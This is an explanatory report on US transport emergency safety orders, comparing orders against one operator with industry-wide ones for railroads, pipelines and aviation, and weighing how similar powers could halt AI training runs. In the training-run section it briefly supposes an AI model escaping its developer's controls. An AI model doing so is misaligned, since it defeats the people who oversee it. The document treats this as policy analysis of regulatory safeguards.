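# Emergency safety orders aimed at one operator or at a whole industry: US transport law and the halting of AI development

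## What an emergency safety order is and whom it can bind

An emergency safety order is a binding government order that takes effect before the company has had a hearing. It can apply to a whole industry or to one company. In August 2013 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) issued its *Emergency Order Establishing Additional Requirements for Attendance and Securement*, which required every railroad on the general US rail system to change how it secures unattended trains carrying hazardous materials. That December, the FRA's Emergency Order No. 29 required one commuter railroad, Metro-North in New York, to put a second qualified employee in the cab wherever the speed limit drops sharply, until the railroad had changed its signals.

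Three agencies within the US Department of Transportation issue such orders. The FRA enforces the federal railroad safety laws. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates gas and oil pipelines, and runs a separate program for hazardous materials that travel by other means, such as rail and air. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards for aircraft and the people who fly them, and operates the air traffic control system. Congress gave the railroad and pipeline powers to the Secretary of Transportation, who has delegated them to the heads of the FRA and PHMSA. The FAA Administrator holds the aviation power directly. Congress created the railroad power in 1970. In 2026 lawmakers proposed comparable powers over companies that train large AI models.

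### Acting before the hearing

An agency that wants to restrict a company normally gives it notice, hears its side and then decides. With an emergency order, the agency decides first and hears the company afterwards, usually because of some form of imminent hazard. PHMSA's rule *Pipeline Safety* (2019) has the most exact wording. It defines an imminent hazard as a condition that presents a substantial likelihood of death, serious illness, severe injury or substantial endangerment to health, property or the environment, where the harm "may occur before the reasonably foreseeable completion date of a formal proceeding" to lessen the risk. The U.S. Code has nearly the same definition for the transport of hazardous materials.

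Imminence in this sense depends on how long a formal proceeding would take, not on a fixed number of days. A hazard likely to kill someone in the sixth month is imminent if the proceeding would take eight months, but not if it would take one. A slower ordinary procedure therefore lets an agency act on more hazards without going through it.

The railroad and aviation statutes do not include this comparison. For railroads, under the U.S. Code section *Emergency authority*, the Secretary must find that an unsafe condition or practice causes an emergency involving a hazard of death, injury or significant environmental harm. For aviation, the FAA Administrator must conclude that air commerce faces a safety emergency and that the agency has to act at once.

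The history of hazardous cargo best illustrates the case for acting first. Before Congress changed the law in 2005, the Department of Transportation could stop a dangerous shipment only by asking the Department of Justice to file a civil action and seek a restraining order or an injunction. According to PHMSA, judges could rarely grant one before the shipment had arrived.

Emergency orders let agencies act quickly, but on thin evidence. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), it had found "some similarities" between two crashes and wanted to investigate whether they shared a cause. The FRA issued its August 2013 order less than a month after a runaway oil train derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and before Canadian investigators had reached final conclusions. Either agency could have been wrong about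 the cause, and the companies would have borne the cost of the mistake before they could contest the order.

Congress therefore provides for review afterwards, on terms that vary by industry. A railroad can petition for a formal hearing. If the review is not complete within 30 days of the order being issued, the order lapses unless the Secretary decides in writing that the emergency still exists. This is a fairly weak limit, since the official who issued the order can also extend it. A pipeline operator that receives an order without a prior hearing must get the opportunity for one "as soon as practicable" (U.S. Code, 2018). The 737 MAX order could be challenged by petitioning a federal court of appeals within 60 days.

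In the meantime the company must obey. Each violation of either of the two 2013 railroad orders carried a civil penalty of up to $105,000. A safety advisory, by contrast, contains only recommendations. A week after Metro-North received its order, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced an advisory to the wider industry on the same subject, with suggestions such as evaluating the results of speed tests.

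### One operator, one design or a whole industry

Emergency orders have one of three scopes. A single-operator order names one company or one of its facilities. PHMSA's version is the corrective action order, which the agency can issue before a hearing if delay would probably cause serious harm. PHMSA issued one to Northern Natural Gas after one of the company's pipelines failed near Willow River, Minnesota, in January 2026.

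A fleet-wide order binds everyone who operates a given design. In November 2025 an engine and the pylon holding it to the wing came off an MD-11 during takeoff, and the FAA barred every MD-11 from flight until it had been inspected. Six days later it extended the ban to the MD-10 and DC-10, whose engine pylons are similar. The final text, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), covered 167 US-registered aircraft.

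An industry-wide order binds every operator, or every operator in a class that the agency defines by activity or quantity. The same month, during a government shutdown, the FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut scheduled domestic flights at 40 busy airports.

An emergency order usually covers the operators that have the hazard. A broken pipeline may involve only one company, while a weak engine mounting may exist on every aircraft of the same design, regardless of who owns it or how well they maintain it. The flight cuts were unusual because no airline had done anything wrong and no aircraft had a defect. Air traffic controllers had been working without pay since early October, staffing was unpredictable, and the FAA doubted that the system could safely handle its normal traffic. The agency restricted the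 airlines because their flights were the part of the problem it could reduce immediately.

### Scope and severity

The number of companies an order binds does not determine how much it requires of them. After ExxonMobil's Pegasus pipeline ruptured in Mayflower, Arkansas, in 2013, PHMSA barred the company from restarting the failed segment until the agency was satisfied with the repairs, Insurance Journal (2013) reported. The order issued to Metro-North also bound only one company, but the railroad's trains kept running, with an extra person in the cab.

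Wider orders vary just as much. The 737 MAX order stopped almost all flights by the aircraft. Those already in the air could finish their flights but could not take off again, though the FAA could still permit flights without passengers, for example to reach a repair base. The November 2025 flight cuts were partial, starting at 4 percent on November 7 and due to reach 10 percent a week later. In the same document, the FAA limited commercial space launches and reentries to between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The FAA (2025) ended the restrictions on November 17.

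Many orders stop an activity until the company meets a condition. For example, an MD-11 could fly again only after it had been inspected and any necessary repairs made, using a method that an FAA manager had approved. How long such a stop lasts depends on how soon the regulator can specify what would make the activity safe. That may take weeks for a cracked part, but if nobody yet understands the hazard, the stop can become indefinite.

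The two industry-wide orders restricted their industries but did not halt them. Railroads kept carrying crude oil, and airlines kept flying.

### Rules, orders and the procedures they skip

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies act, divides most binding decisions into rules and orders, and an "emergency order" may be either. A rule is an agency statement "of general or particular applicability and future effect" that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. An order is a final disposition in any matter other than rule making, including licensing, and the process that produces it is called adjudication. A requirement that all new tank cars have thicker steel would be a rule, and a decision to suspend one pilot's license would be an order.

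The number of companies affected does not always determine whether an action is a rule or an order, though. The words "or particular" mean that a rule can concern a single firm, and the act lists approving future rates and corporate structures as examples of rule making. An order can also affect many companies. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX by an order under its emergency power, but it grounded the MD-11 by an airworthiness directive, which is a rule requiring action on every aircraft of a given design. The practical effect on airlines with these aircraft was much the same. Both actions fit the definition of an emergency order because they took effect before the airlines had a chance to be heard.

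The form determines which procedure the agency skips. When it issues an emergency order to a single operator, it typically skips a hearing for the company. When it issues an emergency rule, it skips notice and comment, the normal procedure for making rules. The Congressional Research Service describes the steps in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone interested can send written comments, which the agency must consider. It then publishes the final rule with a short statement of its basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The procedure warns people of changes in the law and gives the agency a chance to find its mistakes.

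An agency can skip these steps for good cause, that is, when they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include that finding and brief reasons in the rule. In the MD-11 directive, the FAA reasoned that the danger was too serious to let the aircraft fly while the agency collected comments, and it invited comments afterwards, until January 8, 2026. Courts read the exception narrowly, but accept it most readily when delay would endanger the public and the agency has documented the danger.

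Agencies often cite good cause. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, studied the rules that agencies issued from 2003 to 2010. Agencies issued about 35 percent of major rules, broadly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, without first publishing a proposal, and they cited good cause for about 77 percent of those. For other rules the figures were 44 and 61 percent. Multiplying the shares shows that agencies cited good cause for roughly 27 percent of all rules in each group. Most of these rules did not concern emergencies such as an engine falling off. Agencies often cited other exceptions as well.

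Rules that agencies issue this way also tend to last. An interim final rule takes effect on publication, and the agency typically promises to consider comments and replace it with a final version. The Congressional Research Service cites figures from Dan Bosch of the American Action Forum, a think tank, who found that agencies did not issue the final version 69 percent of the time under President Obama and 82 percent of the time under the first Trump administration.

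In the pipeline law, Congress barred PHMSA from using an emergency order as a substitute for notice and comment. If an order has been in force for more than 365 days, the agency must check whether the imminent hazard still exists, then either rescind the order or begin a rulemaking as soon as practicable.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

Applying this to AI requires knowing what an order would stop. A large AI model contains billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the process of setting them. In pretraining, usually the first stage, thousands of specialized chips work through trillions of small pieces of text, called tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Developers then train the model further, for instance by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing what succeeds.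 A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and training it can occupy a large data center for months. Developers save copies of the model during training, so they can stop and resume later.

A compute threshold is a set amount of training computation, for example 10^26 arithmetic operations, used to classify models. A common estimate is that pretraining takes six operations per token for each parameter in use. A model that uses one trillion parameters on each of 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations. The run would take about 96 days on 30,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun to train a model above the threshold in a given law or bill.

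Such a line is attractive because a developer can calculate the total before it starts. But computation is only a proxy for danger, because as methods improve, developers can build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Transport regulators use proxies too. The FRA's 2013 restriction on leaving trains unattended applied to trains with 20 or more carloads of flammable liquid, although a train with 19 is also dangerous.

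If the US government had to halt AI training in an emergency, it would have to choose between ordering one developer to stop and ordering every developer training above 10^26 operations to stop. An order against one developer would suit a hazard that officials had traced to that company, such as a model escaping its controls, but it would leave competitors free to continue similar work. The broader order would cover those competitors, including some against whom the government had no evidence. It would also go further than the railroad order of 2013 or the flight cuts of 2025, because it would stop all training above the threshold.

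## Pipelines: from orders against one operator to the industry-wide power of 2016

Until 2016, PHMSA could order an individual pipeline company to shut down immediately, but it could not issue a comparable order for a hazard that many companies shared. Congress then gave it that power, with more conditions than the older one.

### Corrective action orders

The older power is the corrective action order, which section 60112 of title 49 of the U.S. Code authorizes. PHMSA must first find that a particular pipeline facility "is or would be hazardous to life, property, or the environment". The agency's final rule on emergency orders in the Federal Register (2019) lists the factors it must consider where relevant, including the pipe's age and manufacturer, the material it carries and the pressure needed to move it, the soil and climate along the route, and how many people live nearby. PHMSA can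 then suspend or restrict the use of the facility, or require inspection, testing, repair or replacement.

The company's hearing is informal, whether PHMSA holds it before the order or, in an urgent case, afterwards. A "presiding official" conducts it, according to the pipeline regulations in the eCFR, the online Code of Federal Regulations. For less urgent risks, PHMSA has a slower procedure, the safety order, which it must first propose to the operator.

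PHMSA can meet this standard fairly easily. It does not have to show that the harm could come before a formal proceeding ended, and the listed factors do not include the economic cost of a shutdown. The main restriction, as PHMSA described the statute in 2016, is that it cannot issue a corrective action order to more than one owner or operator.

### The Keystone rupture of April 2025

The Keystone pipeline carries crude oil from Hardisty, Alberta, to terminals in Illinois and Oklahoma. On the morning of April 8, 2025, it ruptured near Kathryn, North Dakota, and spilled about 3,500 barrels into a field, according to PHMSA's *Failure Investigation Report* (2026). An employee of the operator, South Bow, was working at a pump station about 1,650 feet away. The employee heard a bang, saw oil spraying into the air and triggered the emergency shutdown about a minute later. Controllers in Calgary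 then shut down the whole pipeline, and valves had isolated the broken segment within about eight minutes of the rupture. The accident injured no one but cost nearly $53 million.

PHMSA issued its corrective action order on April 11. The oil had stopped flowing three days earlier, so the order's main effect was to prevent South Bow from deciding for itself when and how to restart the pipeline. Anchondo (2025), in *Keystone oil pipeline needs fixes after rupture, agency says*, reported that a stretch of roughly 45 miles had to stay shut until PHMSA authorized its use. South Bow's *Incident response* lists other requirements, including a pressure limit, a review of earlier inspections, laboratory tests on the broken pipe and a root cause analysis. In its *Letter of Commitment* (2025), South Bow also promised to go over its repair plan with PHMSA's regional staff, submit a restart plan and restart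 the line in daylight.

The shutdown was short. South Bow removed about 60 feet of pipe on April 13 and had permission to restart by the next day, but bad weather delayed the aerial patrols it needed before restarting, according to Bloomberg Law's *Keystone Pipeline Operator Gets Regulatory Approval to Restart* (2025). The pipeline returned to service on the evening of April 16.

It did so at lower pressure. The pipe's design pressure was 1,440 pounds per square inch, but PHMSA had lowered the maximum to 1,296 after a spill in 2022, and the pipe was operating at 1,252 when it broke. The new limit at the nearby pump station was 1,000, about 80 percent of the pressure when the pipe broke. PHMSA also made South Bow lower the maximum on every other part of Keystone with the same pipe diameter, seam type and manufacturing characteristics.

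PHMSA allowed this restart before anyone had established why the pipe failed. Its investigators did not observe the laboratory tests in Houston until late April, and it completed its report in March 2026, 11 months after the order. It could allow the restart without knowing the cause because lower pressure puts less stress on the steel, whatever the defect. AI training has no obvious equivalent. Making a developer train at 80 percent of its usual speed would delay a dangerous model but probably not make it safer.

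PHMSA eventually traced the rupture to a manufacturing defect. Berg Steel Pipe had made the pipe in Florida in 2008 with its edges meeting at the wrong angle and its inner and outer welds out of line. A crack formed while the pipe was on its way to North Dakota, and 15 years of changing pressure enlarged it. Two ultrasonic inspections in 2020 missed the crack, although one contractor calculated that it already extended 30 to 50 percent of the way through the wall, deep enough for the equipment to detect.

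This was at least the fifth corrective action order for Keystone. PHMSA had issued others after spills in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2022. In 2021 the Government Accountability Office reported, in *Keystone Pipeline Safety*, that the pipeline's accident history resembled that of others but that its spills had become more severe. The pipe that ruptured in 2019 also came from Berg in 2008 and had similar misalignments. The operator then changed its inspections to look for cracks along the seam, but they missed the one that caused the 2025 rupture. PHMSA concluded that the company could have checked its inspections by filling the line with water at very high pressure, but had not done so. All these orders went to the right pipeline, but an order to a single operator works only if someone then finds the defect.

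An order against one operator can still cover a lot of pipe. PHMSA's *Corrective Action Order (Amended)* (2023), issued after the 2022 spill, added requirements for both main phases of Keystone as well as for the segment that had failed. But PHMSA could not have extended that order to another company with the same kind of pipe.

### The gap before 2016

When several companies had the same hazard, PHMSA could issue a separate order to each company or publish an advisory bulletin. A bulletin reached the whole industry but contained only recommendations. PHMSA wrote in 2016 that it had no enforcement tool for immediate threats to the wider industry.

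PHMSA's claim slightly overstates the problem, because the agency could also issue a binding rule without notice and comment, as the FAA later did for the MD-11. PHMSA used that power to publish the document containing the claim. But an emergency rule amends the regulations, so the agency has to repeal or replace it when the danger has passed, whereas an order can end once the hazard does.

Congress authorized industry-wide emergency orders in section 16 of the *Protecting our Infrastructure of Pipelines and Enhancing Safety Act of 2016* (PIPES Act), which became law on June 22, 2016. The provision is now section 60117(p) of title 49, and was originally subsection (o). The power resembles the department's power over other shipments of hazardous materials, and Congress told PHMSA to copy parts of the review procedure used for those shipments.

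### How the 2016 power works

PHMSA must first determine that an unsafe condition or practice is an imminent hazard or is causing one. It can then impose restrictions, prohibitions or safety measures on pipeline owners and operators, but "only to the extent necessary to abate the imminent hazard". For example, it should not order a shutdown if lowering the pressure would remove the danger.

Before issuing the order, the agency must consider, as appropriate, how it would affect public health and safety, the national or regional economy, national security, and operators' ability to keep serving customers. It must also consult other federal agencies, states and pipeline experts as it considers appropriate. These duties make sense for an order that could affect many companies at once. Shutting down dozens of gas utilities in January could leave people without heat, which is a more serious harm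 than the expense of shutting down one crude oil line.

The order must describe the hazard, the companies it covers, what they have to do and how they can get relief. PHMSA also has to explain how it took the likely effects into account, how it tailored the order to the hazard, and why a corrective action order or a safety order would not be enough. This last requirement means PHMSA has to consider the narrower tools first, although Congress did not set a minimum number of operators for an emergency order. A law on halting AI development could likewise require a regulator, before stopping all developers, to explain why an order against one would not be enough.

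Any operator that the order binds and harms can petition PHMSA to change or end it. The petition moves quickly:

- Within three days, PHMSA must send any request for a formal hearing to the department's Office of Hearings. Its lawyers have five days to respond to the petition.
- An administrative law judge, who works for the department but hears cases under formal rules, can then order the production of evidence and examine witnesses. The judge must send a report and recommendation to the Associate Administrator for Pipeline Safety by day 25.
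- The operator has a few days to object, and the Associate Administrator must decide by day 30.

If the Associate Administrator misses that deadline, the order ends unless the head of PHMSA determines in writing that the imminent hazard still exists. The 30 days run from the petition, whereas the railroad deadline runs from the order. A pipeline order that nobody challenges therefore has no expiry date and continues until PHMSA finds in writing that the hazard is over or a court ends the order.

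Twenty-five days leaves very little time for technical evidence. The Keystone investigation took 11 months, even though PHMSA had the broken pipe and the operator's cooperation. A judge could probably assess whether PHMSA had good reason to suspect a hazard, but would rarely learn what caused an accident.

An operator can go to a federal district court after the agency's decision, or after the head of PHMSA has extended the order. The court must expedite the case. Going to court does not suspend the order.

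Congress also barred emergency orders from amending the Code of Federal Regulations or changing the department's duty to follow notice and comment. PHMSA itself added a requirement, which no commenter had requested, to check after 365 days whether the hazard still exists and to begin a rulemaking if it does. This safeguard is useful but weak, because PHMSA set no deadline for finishing the rulemaking and the order can remain in force in the meantime.

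### The industry's objections

The PIPES Act gave PHMSA 60 days to issue temporary regulations and 270 days to issue final ones. PHMSA published the temporary regulations on October 14, 2016, 114 days after the Act became law. It did not ask for comments first, arguing that the 60-day deadline made that impracticable. The final rule was due in March 2017 and came out in October 2019.

Eight commenters, mostly pipeline companies and trade associations, responded to the interim rule. They generally supported the new power, but four of the trade groups' submissions objected that PHMSA had not sought comments before issuing the rule. PHMSA replied that Congress had ordered it to act quickly and that it had accepted comments afterwards. The first reason is somewhat unconvincing given how late the rule was. Most of the other objections concerned the procedure for challenging an order, and PHMSA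 accepted many of them.

| Subject | Interim rule, 2016 | Final rule, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for an order | Included a violation of pipeline law | An unsafe condition or practice |
| "Only to the extent necessary" | In PHMSA's explanation but not in the regulation | In the regulation |
| Formal hearing | PHMSA could refuse if the petition showed no dispute about important facts | Available to every petitioner that requests it |
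| Burden of proof | Not specified | PHMSA must show that the order is more likely than not valid |
| Notice of the order | Federal Register and PHMSA's website | Also direct delivery to operators that PHMSA expects the order to affect |
| Time to object to the judge's report | One day | Two or five days, depending on when the report arrives |
| Orders lasting more than a year | No special provision | PHMSA must reassess the hazard |

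The right to a formal hearing was probably the most important change. American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, which represents refiners, said that after an accident even the operator may not know the facts. Such a company could hardly list the facts it disputed, yet the interim rule would have let PHMSA deny it a hearing for not listing them. The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America (INGAA) added that an emergency order could affect energy supplies and the whole economy, so operators needed to build a record before an independent judge. PHMSA agreed to forward every request for a formal hearing.

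Chaparral Energy, an oil and gas company, asked for the same formal hearings for corrective action orders. PHMSA refused, partly because the request was outside the scope of the rule. It also noted in the Federal Register that Congress had let companies request a formal hearing in a PHMSA enforcement case only in the 2016 act, "presumably because emergency orders potentially can have much broader impacts". On this reading, companies get more procedural protection when an order covers more of them, even though an order can cost a company just as much when it is the only one covered.

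Several trade groups argued that breaking a pipeline regulation should not by itself justify an emergency order. The American Petroleum Institute and the Association of Oil Pipe Lines said it would be unfair for PHMSA to find a violation before the operator could respond. PHMSA removed violations from the grounds for an order, but said it could still describe possible violations as part of the evidence. It would use its ordinary enforcement process to decide whether a company had broken the law.

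In its comments, Chaparral also asked that companies be allowed to challenge emergency orders directly in a federal court of appeals, as they can with corrective action orders, instead of having to start in a district court. PHMSA replied that Congress had specifically chosen district courts for emergency orders, so the agency could not change this by regulation.

Chaparral also worried that a company might lose its right to sue if it did not first object to the judge's report. PHMSA confirmed that the company would keep that right. The agency also said that one company could not bring two lawsuits, one against an extension of the order and another against the decision on its petition. But the rule does not require different companies to sue in the same district, so judges in different districts could disagree about the same order.

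PHMSA was less willing to give up control over how it handled an emergency. INGAA argued that the act always required consultation, and that PHMSA should, for example, speak to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission before issuing an order to any pipeline the commission regulates. PHMSA insisted that it could decide when consultation was appropriate. It also kept the power to combine similar petitions without the companies' consent, though it agreed that they could be separated if circumstances changed. The American Gas Association and INGAA asked whether a company that fixed the problem early could leave the order before the others, and PHMSA said it could.

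### The record of use

The final rule gives three examples of when PHMSA might use the power: a natural disaster that affects many pipelines in one region, a serious flaw in pipe or other equipment, and an accident that shows a common industry practice to be unsafe. PHMSA had held the power for more than three years by then, but the rule mentions no emergency order that the agency had issued. This suggests, but does not prove, that PHMSA had not yet used the power. The rule cannot show whether the agency has used it since.

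PHMSA has clearly used corrective action orders much more readily than emergency orders. Keystone helps to explain why, since a defect in thousands of pieces of pipe does not require an industry-wide order if they all belong to one company. A flaw in pipe manufacturing is one of the agency's examples of a reason for an emergency order. But Berg made three production runs for the Keystone project, and PHMSA could cover matching pipe throughout that system with an order to South Bow alone.

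The problem may have extended beyond Keystone. Its pipe predated a 2008 revision of the American Petroleum Institute's manufacturing standard. The older edition did not tell manufacturers to reject pipe with misaligned welds. The revised edition allowed a misalignment of at most 3 millimeters, and the pipe that failed in 2025 had one of 3.7 millimeters. Manufacturers could therefore have met the standard of the time while selling other companies pipe with the same flaw. PHMSA did not say in its report whether other operators have such pipe.

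If PHMSA has rarely or never issued an emergency order, the power may still be useful, because companies may cooperate when they know an order could follow. After the Keystone rupture, PHMSA's acting head, Ben Kochman, said the agency had already secured South Bow's full cooperation and written commitment to repairs, according to World Pipelines' *USDOT issues corrective action order for Keystone Pipeline spill*, but the agency still issued a binding order. Disuse could also mean that few hazards are both urgent and common to many operators, or that the conditions in the 2016 act make it easier to issue separate orders to each operator. Lawmakers might want to copy the power for AI if the threat of an order is enough, even if regulators seldom used it. They might want to relax the conditions if those are too demanding.

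### One defective fitting at 40 operators

Suppose 40 pipeline operators install steel fittings from a batch with brittle welds. One fitting breaks and the escaping gas explodes. Laboratory tests show that its weld was brittle, and sales records suggest who bought the rest of the batch. PHMSA could issue 40 corrective action orders or one emergency order.

If PHMSA issued separate orders, it would have to find that each operator had a particular facility that was hazardous. It could then distinguish between a fitting under a school and one in an empty field, and tell each company which section to shut down. But it would need to know where the fittings were, and a company missing from the sales records would receive no order.

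An emergency order could require every operator with a fitting from the batch to reduce pressure by 20 percent immediately and replace the fitting within 30 days. PHMSA would deliver the order to the operators it knew about and publish it in the Federal Register to notify the others. It might make an exception where a reduction would cut off a town's only gas supply, and release companies from the order as they finished the work. But before issuing the order, it would have to consider the wider effects and decide whom to consult.

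The faster choice depends on how long this preparation takes. Suppose PHMSA can issue two corrective action orders each working day. It would need 20 working days to cover all 40 operators, and the average wait would be 10.5 days. A single emergency order would shorten the average wait only if PHMSA could prepare it in less than 10.5 working days.

PHMSA could also start with the most dangerous sites. If ten operators accounted for three quarters of the total risk, it could send them orders in the first five days. Those ten would wait three days on average, and the other 30 would wait 13. Weighted by risk, the average wait would be 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 13, or 5.5 days. To do better, the emergency order would have to be ready sooner than that, in about half the time it would have if PHMSA didn't put the riskiest operators first. PHMSA could get most of the benefit of both by sending separate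 orders to those ten operators while it prepared an emergency order for the rest.

A challenge to the emergency order could also affect more companies. If one company showed that its own facility was safe, PHMSA could withdraw that company's corrective action order and leave the other 39 in place. PHMSA could likewise release just that company from the emergency order, but an argument that the agency had misunderstood the defect itself could undermine the order for everyone. The first petition would also start a 30-day deadline. PHMSA wrote in 2019 that if it combined several petitions and missed the deadline, the order would expire unless the head of the agency found that the hazard still existed.

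The two approaches may also require different evidence. Suppose each of the 40 operators has a 2 percent chance of a fatal failure before a formal proceeding could end, and the risks are independent. PHMSA might struggle to argue that serious harm was likely at any one company, but the chance of at least one fatal failure across the group is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 percent. A regulator could reason similarly about a group of AI developers, even if none seemed very dangerous alone.

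The pipeline law does not clearly settle whether PHMSA can add the risks together like this. It defines an imminent hazard as a condition relating to "a gas or hazardous liquid pipeline facility", in the singular, which suggests that at least one facility must be dangerous enough by itself. In the Federal Register, however, PHMSA paraphrased this as a condition relating to "one or more pipeline facilities", and the 2016 power was meant to deal with hazards that several operators share.

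## Railroad emergency orders for one railroad and for all

The FRA has a single emergency power that it can use against one railroad or all of them, whereas PHMSA has separate powers for a single pipeline operator and for many. In 2013 the FRA used its power to change how every US railroad left trains of hazardous materials unattended. In 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, it used the same power to stop all trains on the Blackwell Northern Gateway Railroad, whose main line runs about 35 miles from Wellington, Kansas, to Blackwell, Oklahoma.

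### A power without limits on scope

Section 20104 of title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the Secretary of Transportation issue railroad emergency orders. The Secretary must first decide, based on testing, inspection, investigation or research, that unsafe conditions or practices are causing an emergency. The Secretary can then immediately order the restrictions and prohibitions "that may be necessary to abate the situation", without the hearing that railroad law normally requires. The order must describe the hazard and explain how a railroad can get relief, and it can last as long as the emergency does.

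The section does not limit how many railroads an order can bind. The unsafe condition or practice could be one company's weak bridge or a habit shared by hundreds of companies. The section also does not require the FRA to weigh the effect on the economy or explain why a narrower order would not be enough, which PHMSA must do before it issues an industry-wide pipeline order. The FRA follows the same procedure whether it is stopping trains at one road crossing or slowing them across the country.

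Congress has changed the power only slightly since 1970. It restated the power in 1980, and in 2008 it added significant environmental harm to the hazards that justify an order. The section also lets railroad employees who may face imminent injury on the job sue the Secretary in federal district court to compel an order, if the Secretary had no reasonable basis for withholding one.

### 2013: every railroad, then Metro-North

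Emergency Order No. 28 followed the Lac-Mégantic disaster. On the night of July 5, 2013, a Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway train with 72 tank cars of crude oil stopped near Nantes, Quebec, on a slope of about 1.2 percent. Its operator secured it and left. Shortly before midnight a resident reported a fire on the lead locomotive. Firefighters put it out, and the locomotive was shut down when they and a railroad employee left. About an hour later the train began to roll toward Lac-Mégantic, where 63 of the tank cars derailed near the center of town, killing 47 people.

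The railroad was a US company with about 510 miles of track in Maine, Vermont and Quebec, so the FRA could have issued an order to it alone. The agency applied its order to every railroad on the general system because its other evidence came from the whole country. The FRA wrote that since January 2010 its inspectors had recorded nearly 4,950 defects in how railroads secured unattended equipment. Crude oil traffic had also grown from about 65,600 carloads in 2011 to 257,450 in 2012.

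This evidence was broad but fairly weak. The FRA did not say how many trains its inspectors had checked, so the number of defects is a poor measure of how often railroads broke the rules. Human error caused 35.7 percent of train accidents from 2009 to 2012, and improper securement caused about 8.5 percent of the human-error accidents between 2011 and April 2013. Multiplying these shares suggests that securement failures caused only about 3 percent of all train accidents. The agency also called rail transport of hazardous materials extremely safe. In 2011, about 2.2 million shipments led to 20 accidents that released such materials. Its case for an emergency therefore depended on how terrible a rare accident could be. A regulator would probably have to make the same kind of argument for halting AI development.

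The FRA formally found that "gaps in the regulatory scheme" had created an emergency. Since the FRA writes the securement rules, it was declaring its own rules inadequate. An agency could say this about almost any hazard it had not yet regulated, so it could use this reason to justify a wide range of industry-wide orders.

Railroads had until September 1, about a month, to comply. They could no longer leave a train with enough hazardous cargo unattended on a main line or siding, outside a yard or terminal, until they had a plan identifying where and when this would be safe. Crews had to lock the locomotive cab or remove the reverser, the lever that controls the direction of travel. They also had to tell the dispatcher how many hand brakes they had set, along with details such as the train's weight and the slope. A qualified employee had to confirm that the train met the railroad's requirements.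 Other duties applied whatever the cargo, including having a qualified employee inspect any train that emergency responders had been on before anyone left it unattended again.

Each railroad wrote its own plan and notified the FRA, which did not intend to approve the plans. The railroad could then leave trains unattended unless the FRA later found its justification inadequate. The agency may have had little choice, with hundreds of railroads to supervise, but it was relying on the judgment of an industry whose compliance it had just criticized.

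Order 28 was still in force in May 2014. The FRA's *Securement of Unattended Equipment* (2015) made many of the order's requirements permanent almost exactly two years after the order was issued. According to the agency's *FRA Announces Final Rule to Prevent Unattended Trains from Rolling Away* (2015), one of these requirements was that employees who secure a train verify their work with another qualified individual.

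The FRA issued its order to Metro-North much faster, about a week after the accident. On December 1, 2013, a train entered a 30 mph curve at Spuyten Duyvil in the Bronx at about 82 mph. All seven cars and the locomotive derailed, killing four people and injuring more than 60, according to the FRA's *Emergency Order Under 49 U.S.C. 20104 Establishing Requirements for Controlling Passenger Train* (2013).

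Metro-North had an automatic system that slowed a train if the engineer ignored a signal. But the railroad had not programmed it to enforce the lower speed limit at curves like this one, as other railroads had, so safety there depended on the engineer alone. The FRA found that the accident and the missing protection created an emergency.

Emergency Order No. 29 gave Metro-North until December 10 to list every place on its main lines where the speed limit fell by more than 20 mph, and to put a second qualified person in the cab at each one. The railroad had until December 31 to submit a plan for changing its signals, and the FRA would approve or reject the plan within 30 days. The agency could supervise Metro-North this closely because it had only one plan to read. METRO Magazine's *FRA issues Emergency Order to Metro-North following crash* (2013) reported that the railroad's signal crews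 installed new equipment at the Spuyten Duyvil curve that warned engineers and braked the train automatically.

The FRA also cited three earlier accidents on Metro-North's lines that year. In Bridgeport, Connecticut, a train derailed and another hit it, and investigators found broken joint bars, which hold rails together. In West Haven, a train killed a track worker after a trainee controller apparently removed the devices that blocked trains from the work area. The third accident was a freight derailment. The FRA did not report that excessive speed contributed to any of these, so its order addressed the hazard behind only one of the four accidents. The FRA treated the other three as evidence that Metro-North might not be following safety rules in general, which was a reason to single out that railroad.

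Order 29 had no fixed end date because its duration depended on how quickly Metro-North changed its signals. Congress had already required railroads in 2008 to install a more permanent solution, positive train control, a more advanced system that can enforce speed limits automatically.

### 2015: flammable liquids, then Amtrak

In February and early March 2015, three trains carrying crude oil or ethanol derailed and caught fire in Iowa, West Virginia and Illinois. The FRA responded in April with its *Emergency Order Establishing a Maximum Operating Speed of 40 mph* (2015), No. 30. The order applied that limit to trains carrying large amounts of flammable liquid through "high-threat urban areas", a list of metropolitan areas that the Transportation Security Administration drew up for security purposes.

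The limit would not have slowed any of the three trains, which derailed at about 24, 33 and 23 mph. The FRA acknowledged that accidents had happened below 40 mph, but it was trying to make a future derailment in a city less severe. A train's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so slowing from 50 to 40 mph removes 36 percent of the energy (1 − (40/50)²) and makes it likely that fewer tank cars will break open.

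The FRA also considered lower speed limits but rejected them, partly for safety reasons. Slower trains might have to stop on main tracks and move in and out of sidings more often, and shippers might send more trains to make up for the delays. The agency was also concerned about interstate commerce and delays to passenger trains. The railroad statute did not require it to consider any of these effects, but it is hard to write a sensible order for a whole network without considering them.

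Order 30 required fairly little change from the largest railroads. In February 2014 they had volunteered to observe the same 40 mph limit in the same areas for trains carrying large amounts of crude oil with at least one older DOT-111 tank car. One of them, BNSF, had since lowered its limit to 35 mph in large municipal areas. The order made the 40 mph limit compulsory for every railroad and extended it to ethanol and to newer cars built to a stronger industry standard.

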